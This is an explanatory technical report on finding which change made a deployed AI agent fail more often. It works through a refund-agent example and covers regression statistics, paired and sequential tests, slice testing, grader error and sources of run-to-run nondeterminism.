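# Finding which change made a deployed AI agent fail: model, prompt, tools or environment

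## The parts of a deployed agent that can change

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so to pay out a refund or edit a file it needs software that passes it the task, runs the tools it calls and returns their results. Engineers call this software the harness. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the formula "agent = model + harness" spread in early 2026 through a series of engineering articles from the software company LangChain.

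In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found companies using agents to prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, help sales staff and sort through software incidents. Reliability was the builders' biggest development problem. An agent can work well for months and then start to fail more often. The reason can be hard to find because several organisations own parts of the agent and change them on their own schedules.

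### One run, step by step

The example throughout is a support agent like the one sketched in Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent can look up the shop's policy, verify the customer's identity, process a refund of up to $100 and send a confirmation. The order of events below follows Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), which explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. A refund agent can use the same loop.

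A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools with descriptions, perhaps notes from earlier conversations, and the customer's message. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on computers belonging to the company that sells access to the model. Serving software there splits the text into tokens, which are fragments of words coded as numbers. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one. These two steps repeat until the output is complete.

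The output is either a message to the customer or a tool call. Here it calls the identity check with the order number. The harness runs the check, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next outputs call the policy lookup, then the refund tool, then the confirmation. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Each round sends all the earlier text again, so a mistake in the second step is still in the prompt at the fifth. The context window is the most text a model can handle at once. When a long run nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction, which can lose details.

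A trace is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe the trace format that their teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services use. Each trace covers one user message and the agent's reply, with a timed entry for every model call, memory access and tool use. A trace can look fine when the result is wrong, so Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the database may hold no reservation. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the right amount went back to the right customer.

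### The components and who controls them

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as a tuple *A* = (π, *T*, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, *T* is the set of tools, μ is the model with its version and sampling settings, and ω is the orchestration logic that governs the order of steps. This is a reasonable list of what an operator deploys, but it leaves out the provider's serving software and everything outside the system that the agent interacts with. An agent can therefore start behaving differently while all four components stay the same.

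In this report, a component is any part of the deployed system that can change separately: model, serving software, prompt, harness, tools or environment. A configuration is the full set of component versions in use during a run. Some engineers define the harness more broadly. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes tool descriptions and model settings in it. That definition suits building an agent, but finding which change caused a failure requires a finer division, because different people can change a tool description and a retry rule on different days.

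| Part | Who controls it | Do operators hear of changes? | Can the operator revert them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider; the operator picks a version | Yes, for new versions and retirements | Until the provider retires the old version |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider | Sometimes | No |
| System prompt | Mostly the operator | Yes, the operator makes them | Yes, from a saved copy |
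| Harness settings | The operator, or the vendor of a ready-made harness | From the team or the vendor's release notes | Usually |
| Tool definitions and behaviour | Whoever runs the tool | Depends on the owner | Only for the operator's own tools |
| Stored memory | Nobody directly; it builds up from past runs | No | Only from a saved copy |
| Outside data and users' requests | Customers and third parties | Rarely | No |

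Model weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model. Most operators never hold them, and 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models. Operators control only the model name in the request. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. An alias can point to different models over time. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. Bhardwaj opens with a scenario in which a provider silently updates a model and an agent's accuracy at routing support tickets drops from 93% on Monday to 71% by Wednesday. This can happen to an operator who uses an alias, but one who uses a fixed Anthropic ID can rule out a change in weights.

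A team can go back to an old model only while the provider still runs it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a minimum notice of 60 days for publicly released models. Anthropic announced the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and requests to it on Anthropic's own platforms have failed since 30 November. A team that switched models in the last week and now suspects the switch caused a failure can no longer run the old version there for comparison. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep an old model in service beside the new one, because prompts and tests come to fit one model's behaviour and a newer model can break them.

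The serving software can change under a fixed model ID. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic among the parts that may change, and names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to behave differently. Operators can do little to check this from outside. The hardware also varies. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, each needing its own optimisations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Providers do announce some changes. OpenAI kept the model names the same when it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but it announced the fix on 25 September 2026 and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. Providers can also take control of settings that operators used to choose. Anthropic removed temperature,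 which adjusts how random the choice of each token is, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

The system prompt is the part operators change most freely, usually by hand. In the survey of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues, 34% of the agents used prompts that people had written themselves, and another 45% used prompts that people had drafted with a model's help. About half of the prompts were under 500 tokens, though a few exceeded 10,000. A small edit can greatly change an agent's behavior. According to Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in Willison (2026), the model merged duplicated code in about 75% of runs on small coding tasks when one added sentence told it that it owned the code, compared with under 10% without that sentence.

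Old prompt text is easy to restore if somebody kept it, but the operator may not have written all of it. In Codex, Bolin explains, OpenAI's server supplies the system message and sets the order of the opening items, while the software on the user's machine supplies the instructions and the tool list. Those instructions are specific to the model by default, so a user who switches models also switches instructions. A log that records only "model changed" leaves out the change in instructions.

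Harness settings include how often to retry a failed tool, when to compact the conversation and when to stop. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their own harness and so controlled these settings. Some teams rent one instead. OpenAI has offered a managed version of the Codex harness since September 2026, and on 30 October it changed a default so that compaction runs in the background while the agent works. Customers can restore the old behaviour with one setting, but those who missed the notice have been running a new configuration without having deployed anything.

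A tool has a definition and a behaviour, and either can change without the other. The definition is the name, description and list of inputs included in the model's prompt, so rewording it is in effect a prompt change. The behaviour is what the tool does and what it returns. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. An operator can roll back its own refund tool but not one run by a payment company.

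The harness stores and maintains an agent's memory, but the contents behave more like the environment because they can change without a release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides memory into the current context, a scratchpad for work in progress and a long-term database. Kohl and colleagues describe a memory of past observations, thoughts and actions, to which the model's own output adds material for later use. So the same agent given the same request in March and in June may work from different notes, even if nothing was released in between.

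The environment is everything else the agent interacts with: order records, websites, accounts, and customers and their requests. An environment shift is a change in any of these that the operator did not deploy. These shifts often happen without an announcement. A shop cannot make its customers ask last month's questions again, but it can save the old requests and records and run the agent on those.

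### Which step, which component, which change

People who ask what went wrong with an agent may want to know which step of the run went wrong, which component is faulty, or which change made things worse. These three questions can each have a different answer.

Suppose the refund agent's harness cuts off every tool result after 2,000 characters. Order records are short, so the limit has no effect for eight months. Then the warehouse team adds product descriptions to the records, which pushes the purchase date past the limit. The agent refunds a coat that the customer bought over a year ago. The step that went wrong is the call to the refund tool or, on a stricter reading, the lookup that returned no date. The faulty component is the harness, which drops text without warning. The change that made things worse is the longer order record, though the warehouse team made no mistake in adding the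 descriptions. Undoing that change would stop the bad refunds, but the harness would still cut off the next long record.

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a fault as a candidate cause of an error, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a violation of the promised service. Here, the cut-off is the fault, the missing date is the error, and the refund for the old coat is the failure. An older textbook treatment, *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), calls a fault dormant until the computation or the environment activates it. Providers' systems also contain dormant faults. InfoQ reported that a latent compiler bug affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025.

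An investigator finds the bad step by reading traces. Finding the faulty component requires knowing what each part should do, and catalogues of known defects help with this. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026) sorts 385 real faults into 34 types. A catalogue can't show why failures began on a particular day, so the investigator also has to compare the agent before and after they began.

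When a new model raises a test score, the gain can be misleading if much of it depends on a fault in another component. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra saw a newer model score much better than its predecessor on a test involving database queries. The traces showed that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

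### A refund agent's bad week

The shop tests its refund agent on a fixed set of requests. A run fails if it ends with the wrong result, such as a refund that the policy forbids or no refund when one was due. The agent failed on 8% of the requests last week and 20% this week. The shop would need statistics to judge how likely it is that the rise is more than luck, but we assume for now that the rise is real.

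Four things changed in between:

- M: the shop moved the agent to a new version of the model.
- P: someone added a line to the system prompt.
- T: the refund tool began to return its results in a new format.
- E: a sale started, and the mix of customers' requests shifted.

Each could plausibly be the cause. The new model may interpret the old instructions differently, the new line may have had unintended effects, and the agent may misread the new format. The sale could have affected the test by changing the prices, order records and policies that the agent looks up. This cause is less obvious because the test uses the same requests in both weeks, so harder questions from live customers cannot directly raise the test's failure rate.

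The damage may also come from two changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. With four changes, each either made or not made, the shop has failure rates for only two of the sixteen possible combinations.

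## Establishing that the agent got worse

Before the shop looks for the change that raised its failure rate, it has to establish that the rate rose. Bhardwaj writes a regression as p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new configurations handle a request acceptably, and δ is a margin below which a drop isn't worth acting on. The shop should choose the margin before it sees any results, because afterwards it could pick one that the observed drop exceeds.

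Agents vary from run to run, so a test that passed yesterday and fails today is much weaker evidence of a fault than in ordinary software, where it usually points to one. If a refund agent fails on 8% of requests, about four in five runs of a 20-test suite will include at least one failure, even if nobody has changed anything.

### False alarms and missed regressions

Suppose the shop's test set has 25 requests. Failure rates of 8% last week and 20% this week then mean two failures and five. If the agent had not changed, luck alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in five. This probability is called the p-value. With 100 requests, the same rates mean 8 failures and 20, and the p-value drops to about 1.2%.

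A test for whether an agent got worse can raise a false alarm when there was no decline, or miss a real regression. Many teams follow the convention of accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a decline of a stated size. A team that tests every night at those settings should expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the agent gets worse on one night in a hundred, only about three alarms a year will be real, so it makes sense to repeat the test on fresh runs before investigating.

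A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data. For the shop's 100 requests, the 95% interval for the rise in failures is about 2.5 to 21.5 percentage points. The agent almost certainly got worse, but the shop knows little about how much worse. The separate intervals for the two weeks, about 4% to 15% and 13% to 29%, overlap slightly, but that does not mean nothing changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes methods for reporting this kind of uncertainty along with a model's scores.

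Often there is not enough data to decide whether an agent passes or fails, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs. The lower end of the confidence interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

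A new configuration fails the comparison with an old one if the p-value is below 5% and the observed fall is at least δ. It passes if the p-value is 5% or more and the test was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall of δ. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With δ set to 5 points, the shop's result would be inconclusive for its 25 requests and a fail for its 100 requests.

This rule gives a fail verdict only if the observed fall exceeds the margin, but a regression is defined by the true fall, which could plausibly be only 4 points after 100 requests a week. When the true fall is about the same size as the margin, the rule also misses about half of regressions, because the observed fall lands below the margin about half the time however many runs the shop does. Bhardwaj's theorem wrongly gives a 90% detection rate in this case. The shop should set its margin well below the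 fall it wants to catch.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs needed for each configuration is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and d is the gap between them. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal curve and depend on the risks the shop accepts. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a test that looks only for a rise, z₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of detection, z₂ is 1.282. The square of their sum is about 8.56.

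For a rise from 8% to 20%, the bracket is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.2336, and d² is 0.0144, so the shop needs about 140 runs per configuration. It would need about 1,630 to detect a rise from 8% to 11%, and about 13,300 for a rise from 8% to 9%. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. Even at $5, testing for a one-point rise would cost about $133,000 across both configurations.

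These numbers are enough to show that the failure rate rose, but the shop would need about 410 runs per configuration to show that a true rise of 12 points exceeds a margin of 5. The formula also assumes independent runs. With ten runs on each of 14 requests, the shop would learn a lot about those requests but much less about its customers' other requests. Bhardwaj adds that a provider may update the model halfway through a test, or may return stored answers to repeated inputs, which makes an agent look steadier than it is.

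### Comparing the same requests

The formula treats the two weeks' runs as unrelated, but the shop ran the same requests in both weeks, so easy requests tend to pass both times and hard ones tend to fail both times. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make use of this in *When LLMs get significantly worse* with McNemar's test (1947).

Suppose that 14 of the shop's 100 requests passed last week and fail now, while 2 failed last week and pass now. The test ignores the other 84. If the agent had not changed, each of the 16 flipped results would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 14 or more going from pass to fail would then be about 0.2%, which is much stronger evidence than the 1.2% the shop got without pairing.

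Pairing helps more when fewer results flip. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, a model answers half the questions correctly, and its results flip on 10% of all questions. Pairing cuts the variance of the measured difference to a fifth, so a fifth as many questions give the same precision. If only 3% of the refund agent's results flipped, about 2,600 requests instead of 13,300 would be enough to detect the rise from 8% to 9%. But if the agent is so erratic that last week's result on a request doesn't help predict this week's, pairing doesn't reduce the number of requests needed.

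Kübler and colleagues tried the test on several open models. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with identical settings, 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing only the serving software or the hardware flipped up to 2.8%. The test flagged none of these variants. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of the results with no loss of accuracy, so counting flips is a poor way to spot a regression. The researchers also report detecting a 0.3-point drop in a larger model, but this was one of 17 comparisons and its p-value was 2.5%, so the evidence for the drop is fairly weak. An agent that works through many steps has more chances to diverge than a model answering one question, so its results will probably flip more often.

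The researchers suggest dropping questions that never flip, since they take time to run and add no evidence. They ran a model ten times on a set of 12,032 questions and removed those that came out the same every time. This nearly halved the set and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model caused. Dropping stable questions is riskier when the model itself changes. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied updates between versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that 63.8% of regressions fell on inputs where the model had given the same answer 20 times out of 20. A shop that drops the requests its agent answers most consistently could miss most of the regressions from a new model.

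### Stopping early

The shop can also save runs by checking the results as they come in. It can't repeat an ordinary test after every request and stop when the p-value drops below 5%, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that allows for repeated checks.

Wald's test keeps a running score comparing two hypotheses, here that the new configuration fails on 8% of requests or on 20%. A failure is 2.5 times as likely at the 20% rate as at the 8% rate, so each failure adds the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92. A success is slightly less likely at the 20% rate, so each success subtracts about 0.14. With the same 5% and 10% risks as before, the shop declares a regression if the score reaches 2.89 and clears the agent if it falls to −2.25. The shop could declare a regression after as few as four requests if all of them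 failed, or clear the agent after 17 if all of them succeeded.

On average the test stops after about 35 runs, while a test of fixed size would need about 64. Both numbers are far below 140 because they assume the shop already knows that the old failure rate is 8%. If that rate is a rough estimate from a few dozen runs, the real risk of error is higher than the one the test was designed for.

### AgentAssay's results

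Bhardwaj built Wald's test and several other methods into a tool called AgentAssay and published an evaluation of it in March 2026. Bhardwaj designed and ran the evaluation alone. It covered five models and three kinds of agent (shopping, customer support and coding), and its 7,605 runs cost $227 in total. Most of the runs measured how much behaviour varies. For example, average output ranged from 106 tokens per run for one model to 561 for another.

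In the main experiment, Bhardwaj compared five ways of checking for a regression, repeating each one 25 times on ten combinations of model and agent. Three of the methods use behavioural fingerprints, which are lists of 14 numbers computed from a trace, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how often it recovered from errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs.

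| Method | New runs per check | Mean cost | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, fixed size | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Pass/fail, Wald's test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Wald's test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with the number of runs fitted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, working from stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

Wald's test used 78% fewer runs than the fixed-size test, and fingerprints detected changes where pass/fail testing detected none. However, the agents passed every run, which makes both results less impressive. Bhardwaj had not introduced any regressions, but planned to in later experiments. Wald's test stopped after 22 runs every time because that many straight passes bring the score to the lower boundary. The 78% saving therefore applies to an agent that never fails, and the saving for an agent like the shop's is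 closer to half.

The pass/fail tests correctly found nothing, since the success rate had not fallen. The 86% is the share of comparisons in which the fingerprints differed. Without a known change to look for, nobody can tell how many of those were false alarms. The paper also gives two detection rates as 79% and 98% in its text but 86% and 94% in its results table. The full system's zero cost depends on using stored traces, and Bhardwaj notes in the theory section that these can't test a new version, because it has no traces yet.

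A changed fingerprint does not by itself show a regression, but it could be a useful early warning. If the refund agent starts looking up the policy three times per request, someone should read a few traces, even if every refund is still correct.

### Testing groups of related cases

An overall failure rate can hide a severe problem in a small group of requests. Suppose 5% of the shop's requests involve gift cards, and the agent's failure rate on them rises from 10% to 50%. The overall rate rises by two percentage points, from 8% to 10%, and detecting that takes about 3,500 runs per configuration. If the shop tests gift-card requests separately, about 20 runs per configuration are enough.

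Ma and colleagues made an early case for testing such groups, which they call slices. They had five GPT-3.5 models label online comments and discussions as toxic or harmless, using four different prompts, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these updates. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual answers regressed from right to wrong, too many for a developer to treat each one as a bug. But the overall score was too coarse to show where the regressions were concentrated. In discussions from the software site GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. The models are long out of date, but the argument for slices does not depend on them.

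Testing many slices brings back the risk of false alarms. If the shop tests 20 slices and accepts a 5% risk on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. AgentAssay corrects for this with the standard Holm–Bonferroni method. With 20 slices, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/20, or 0.25%, before the shop can act on it. The next smallest must be below 5%/19, and so on. Each slice needs more runs because these thresholds are stricter.

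Ma and colleagues defined their slices using labels that came with their data, while *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds slices automatically. The tool runs the old version of an agent on the whole test set and computes ten measures from each trace, such as the share of steps spent on testing. A search algorithm then groups the cases into slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. After a change, the tool runs the new version on one to four cases from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse.

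Muse and colleagues tested CASPER, published in August 2026, on a coding agent and 500 real software issues. They tried two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
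| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even the second prompt change, which raised the success rate by almost 25 points, made a fifth of the slices worse. CASPER's ranking scored 7.7% to 49.5% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear in the list. With one case per slice, about a tenth of the test set, the gain was 7.7% to 34%. Larger gains required running more cases per slice, and four per slice is over 40% of the test set.

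The slice counts need some caution because Muse and colleagues counted any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression. Many slices held only five or six issues, so one extra failure was enough. They had also built the slices so that the old version's results within each were as uniform as possible. A slice in which the agent solved every issue could only stay the same or get worse. Some of those slices would probably have "regressed" if the researchers had rerun the unchanged agent, but the study has no such comparison. CASPER is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but a slice at the top of its list still needs a proper test.

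### When the grader is wrong

All these methods depend on a grader, which decides whether each run was acceptable. It can be a fixed rule, a check of the shop's database or another language model. Graders reject some good runs and accept some bad ones. If f is the agent's true failure rate, a the share of good runs the grader rejects and m the share of bad runs it accepts, then

measured failure rate = (1 − f) × a + f × (1 − m)

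Bhardwaj multiplies the probability that the agent is right by the probability that the grader is right. This simpler formula leaves out bad runs that the grader accepts.

Suppose the shop's grader rejects 5% of good runs and accepts 20% of bad ones. True failure rates of 8% and 20% then show up as 11% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 9, and the shop needs about 270 runs per configuration instead of 140. An imperfect grader that stays the same therefore makes regressions harder to detect but doesn't create false ones.

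A change in the grader can make the agent look worse when it isn't. Suppose the agent still fails on 8% of requests, but the company behind the grading model updates it, and it now rejects 15% of good runs. The measured failure rate rises from 11% to 20%, just as it did when the agent really got worse. To check whether the grader has changed, the shop can run this week's grader on last week's saved runs. If they now fail at 20% too, it has. This only works if the shop saved everything the grader takes as input, including the database records.

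Simple grading rules can fail as well. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a set of 5,000 mathematics questions for one model because a mismatch in how the software read the answers brought the model's score close to zero. Bhardwaj recommends using fixed rules where possible and averaging several verdicts when the grader is a language model. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

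### What a fixed test suite misses

The shop's tests check whether the right refund went to the right customer, so they would not catch an agent that also started revealing other customers' addresses. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes separate tests for six kinds of risk, including factual errors, leaks of private data, unfair treatment and deliberate misuse. These tests cover more kinds of failure, but people still have to think of the specific cases. Anthropic's evaluations missed the serving bugs that affected Claude in 2025.

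Some gaps in a test suite can be measured. If an agent has ten tools and its tests only trigger three, the other seven could break without any test failing. Bhardwaj also borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not seen from the number they have seen only once or twice. For agents, the "species" are the different sequences of actions and tool calls in traces. If f₁ sequences appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) remain unseen. A suite that has produced 40 different sequences, 12 of them once and 4 of them twice, has probably missed about 18 more. The estimate only covers requests like those already in the suite, so if the suite has no gift-card request, the estimate leaves out the sequences that request would trigger.

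## Why the same agent does not run the same way twice

An agent that fails a request may succeed when the same request is rerun with nothing changed. This makes it hard for the shop to find out why its failure rate has risen by rerunning a failed request and changing one thing at a time until the failure goes away. Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, and the rest comes from the computers that run the model, from the tools and from the timing of each step.

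### Sampling

The deliberate source of variation between runs is sampling, in which the serving software draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A token with a probability of 30% is chosen in about three runs out of ten. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Computers make random draws using a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, uses a seed to make sampling repeatable above temperature 0. Seeds are less dependable with hosted models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed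 Counterfactual*, sent a hosted model identical requests with identical seeds, and none of four repeated calls gave the same output. The provider may have ignored the seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave the same output.

### Rounding that depends on other customers

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the output can still vary. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 and then another 23.4 gives 1,276, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,277.

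A large model does billions of additions for every token. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and it groups the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The grouping affects how the sums are rounded, so the scores for the refund agent's possible next tokens can depend on how many other customers are using the server. This usually has no effect, because one token scores well above the others, but when the top two are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them.

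In September 2025 Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the main cause of the variation was the changing size of the batch. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work. The lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers that all matched for the first 102 tokens. After the lab rewrote the operations so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

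In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect while studying agents that handle medical records. On a private server that took one request at a time, greedy decoding gave 20 identical answers in each of twelve tests. With other traffic on the server, four of the twelve tests produced more than one answer. A server has to control more than batch size. According to *Vosti* (2026), splitting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored work from earlier requests can also change the result.

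The fix makes serving slower. LMSYS puts the slowdown at 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and about 34% for its own. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs repeatable output can force a whole batch onto the slower method and cut its throughput by 56%. Xin, Feng and colleagues report in *Detent* (November 2026) that their system avoids most of this slowdown. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs. They also found that changing only the load on an ordinary server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. Detent is useful to teams that serve open models themselves, but the shop rents its model and can't install it.

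### Tools, retries and timing

Even a perfectly repeatable model can give a different output when its input changes, and much of an agent's input comes from its tools. If the shop reruns Monday's failed refund on Thursday, the order record may already show a refund, and the return deadline may have passed.

Retries and timing can make runs differ even when the data stay the same. Suppose the identity check usually takes two seconds and the harness times out after five. On a busy afternoon the check takes six, so the harness adds an error message to the prompt and the model has to handle it. Timing can also make runs with the same seed differ. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), which examines scientific results from AI agents, reports two such runs that gave different counts because the results depended on how busy the machine was. With 96 other processes running, one method reproduced only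 one of four results exactly and another reproduced none. After a fix, both reproduced all four.

Retrying does not always fix an agent's first error. In three of the tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied, an agent placed a patient's referral in four of five runs. In the other run, it wrote a malformed request, repeated the mistake when it retried, and never placed the referral.

### How one token changes a whole run

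These differences grow because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Once one token differs between two runs, the model computes the probabilities of all later tokens from different text. A different sentence can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call goes into the prompt, so the two runs continue with different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that had to add a method to the web framework Django. Both runs were at temperature 0 and began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

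In their experiments, runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trace. For one model, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed divergence but did not prevent it. Longer runs have more chances to diverge. If each step has a 5% chance of going a different way, only about 36% of 20-step runs will follow the original to the end.

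Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input, so the tools could not cause runs to differ. Six models ran each of 19 tasks ten times. When runs of the same task differed in their tool calls, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, but less consistent in the arguments they passed to each tool, scoring 0.69.

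Differences in arguments between runs did little harm, since many were just other ways of writing the same name or date. The order of tool calls mattered more. Agents got 90% of runs right on tasks where they kept the same order, compared with 61% where the order varied. Part of that gap may exist because agents are more likely to get easy tasks right and to do them the same way each time. A refund agent has less room for harmless variation in its arguments, because one of them is the amount of money to pay.

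### How much agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on 500 software issues, ten times each, for 60,000 runs. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical attempts at the whole test. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow this range.

Some newer models give steadier scores. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports a standard deviation over three runs of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5's grade and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8's. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Grading the same saved runs three times produced almost as much variation, between 0.8 and 1 point, so some of the variation in an agent's scores can come from the grader.

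An agent's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. If a coin toss decided each of 500 tasks, the overall score would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) compared the results of each task across three runs of the same setup. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% of tasks ended the same way each time, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 on the same claim in another.

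Because identical runs vary, comparing one run before a change with one run after it is a poor way to judge the change. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, but if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

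Two failures of the same request may also have different causes. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small models 50 medical tasks, five times each. At temperature 0.7, one model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 22 of those tasks the benchmark recorded a failure every time, so the score didn't vary even though the orders did. Larger models may well be more consistent. But if the shop reruns a bad refund and gets another bad refund, it should compare the traces before assuming it has reproduced the fault.

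### Three standards of reproducibility

How closely a rerun has to match the original depends on what the shop wants to claim.

| Standard | What has to match | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical replay | Every recorded step | "The harness cut the purchase date out of this order record" |
| Identical replay given the same random draws | Every step, when both runs receive the same random numbers | "Without the new prompt line, this customer would have got the right refund" |
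| Equal distributions of outcomes | How often each outcome occurs over many runs | "The new prompt line makes bad refunds more common" |

Identical replay is useful for checking what the software did with a known input. For example, the shop can feed the saved order record back into the harness without running the model. If the purchase date disappears again, the harness dropped it.

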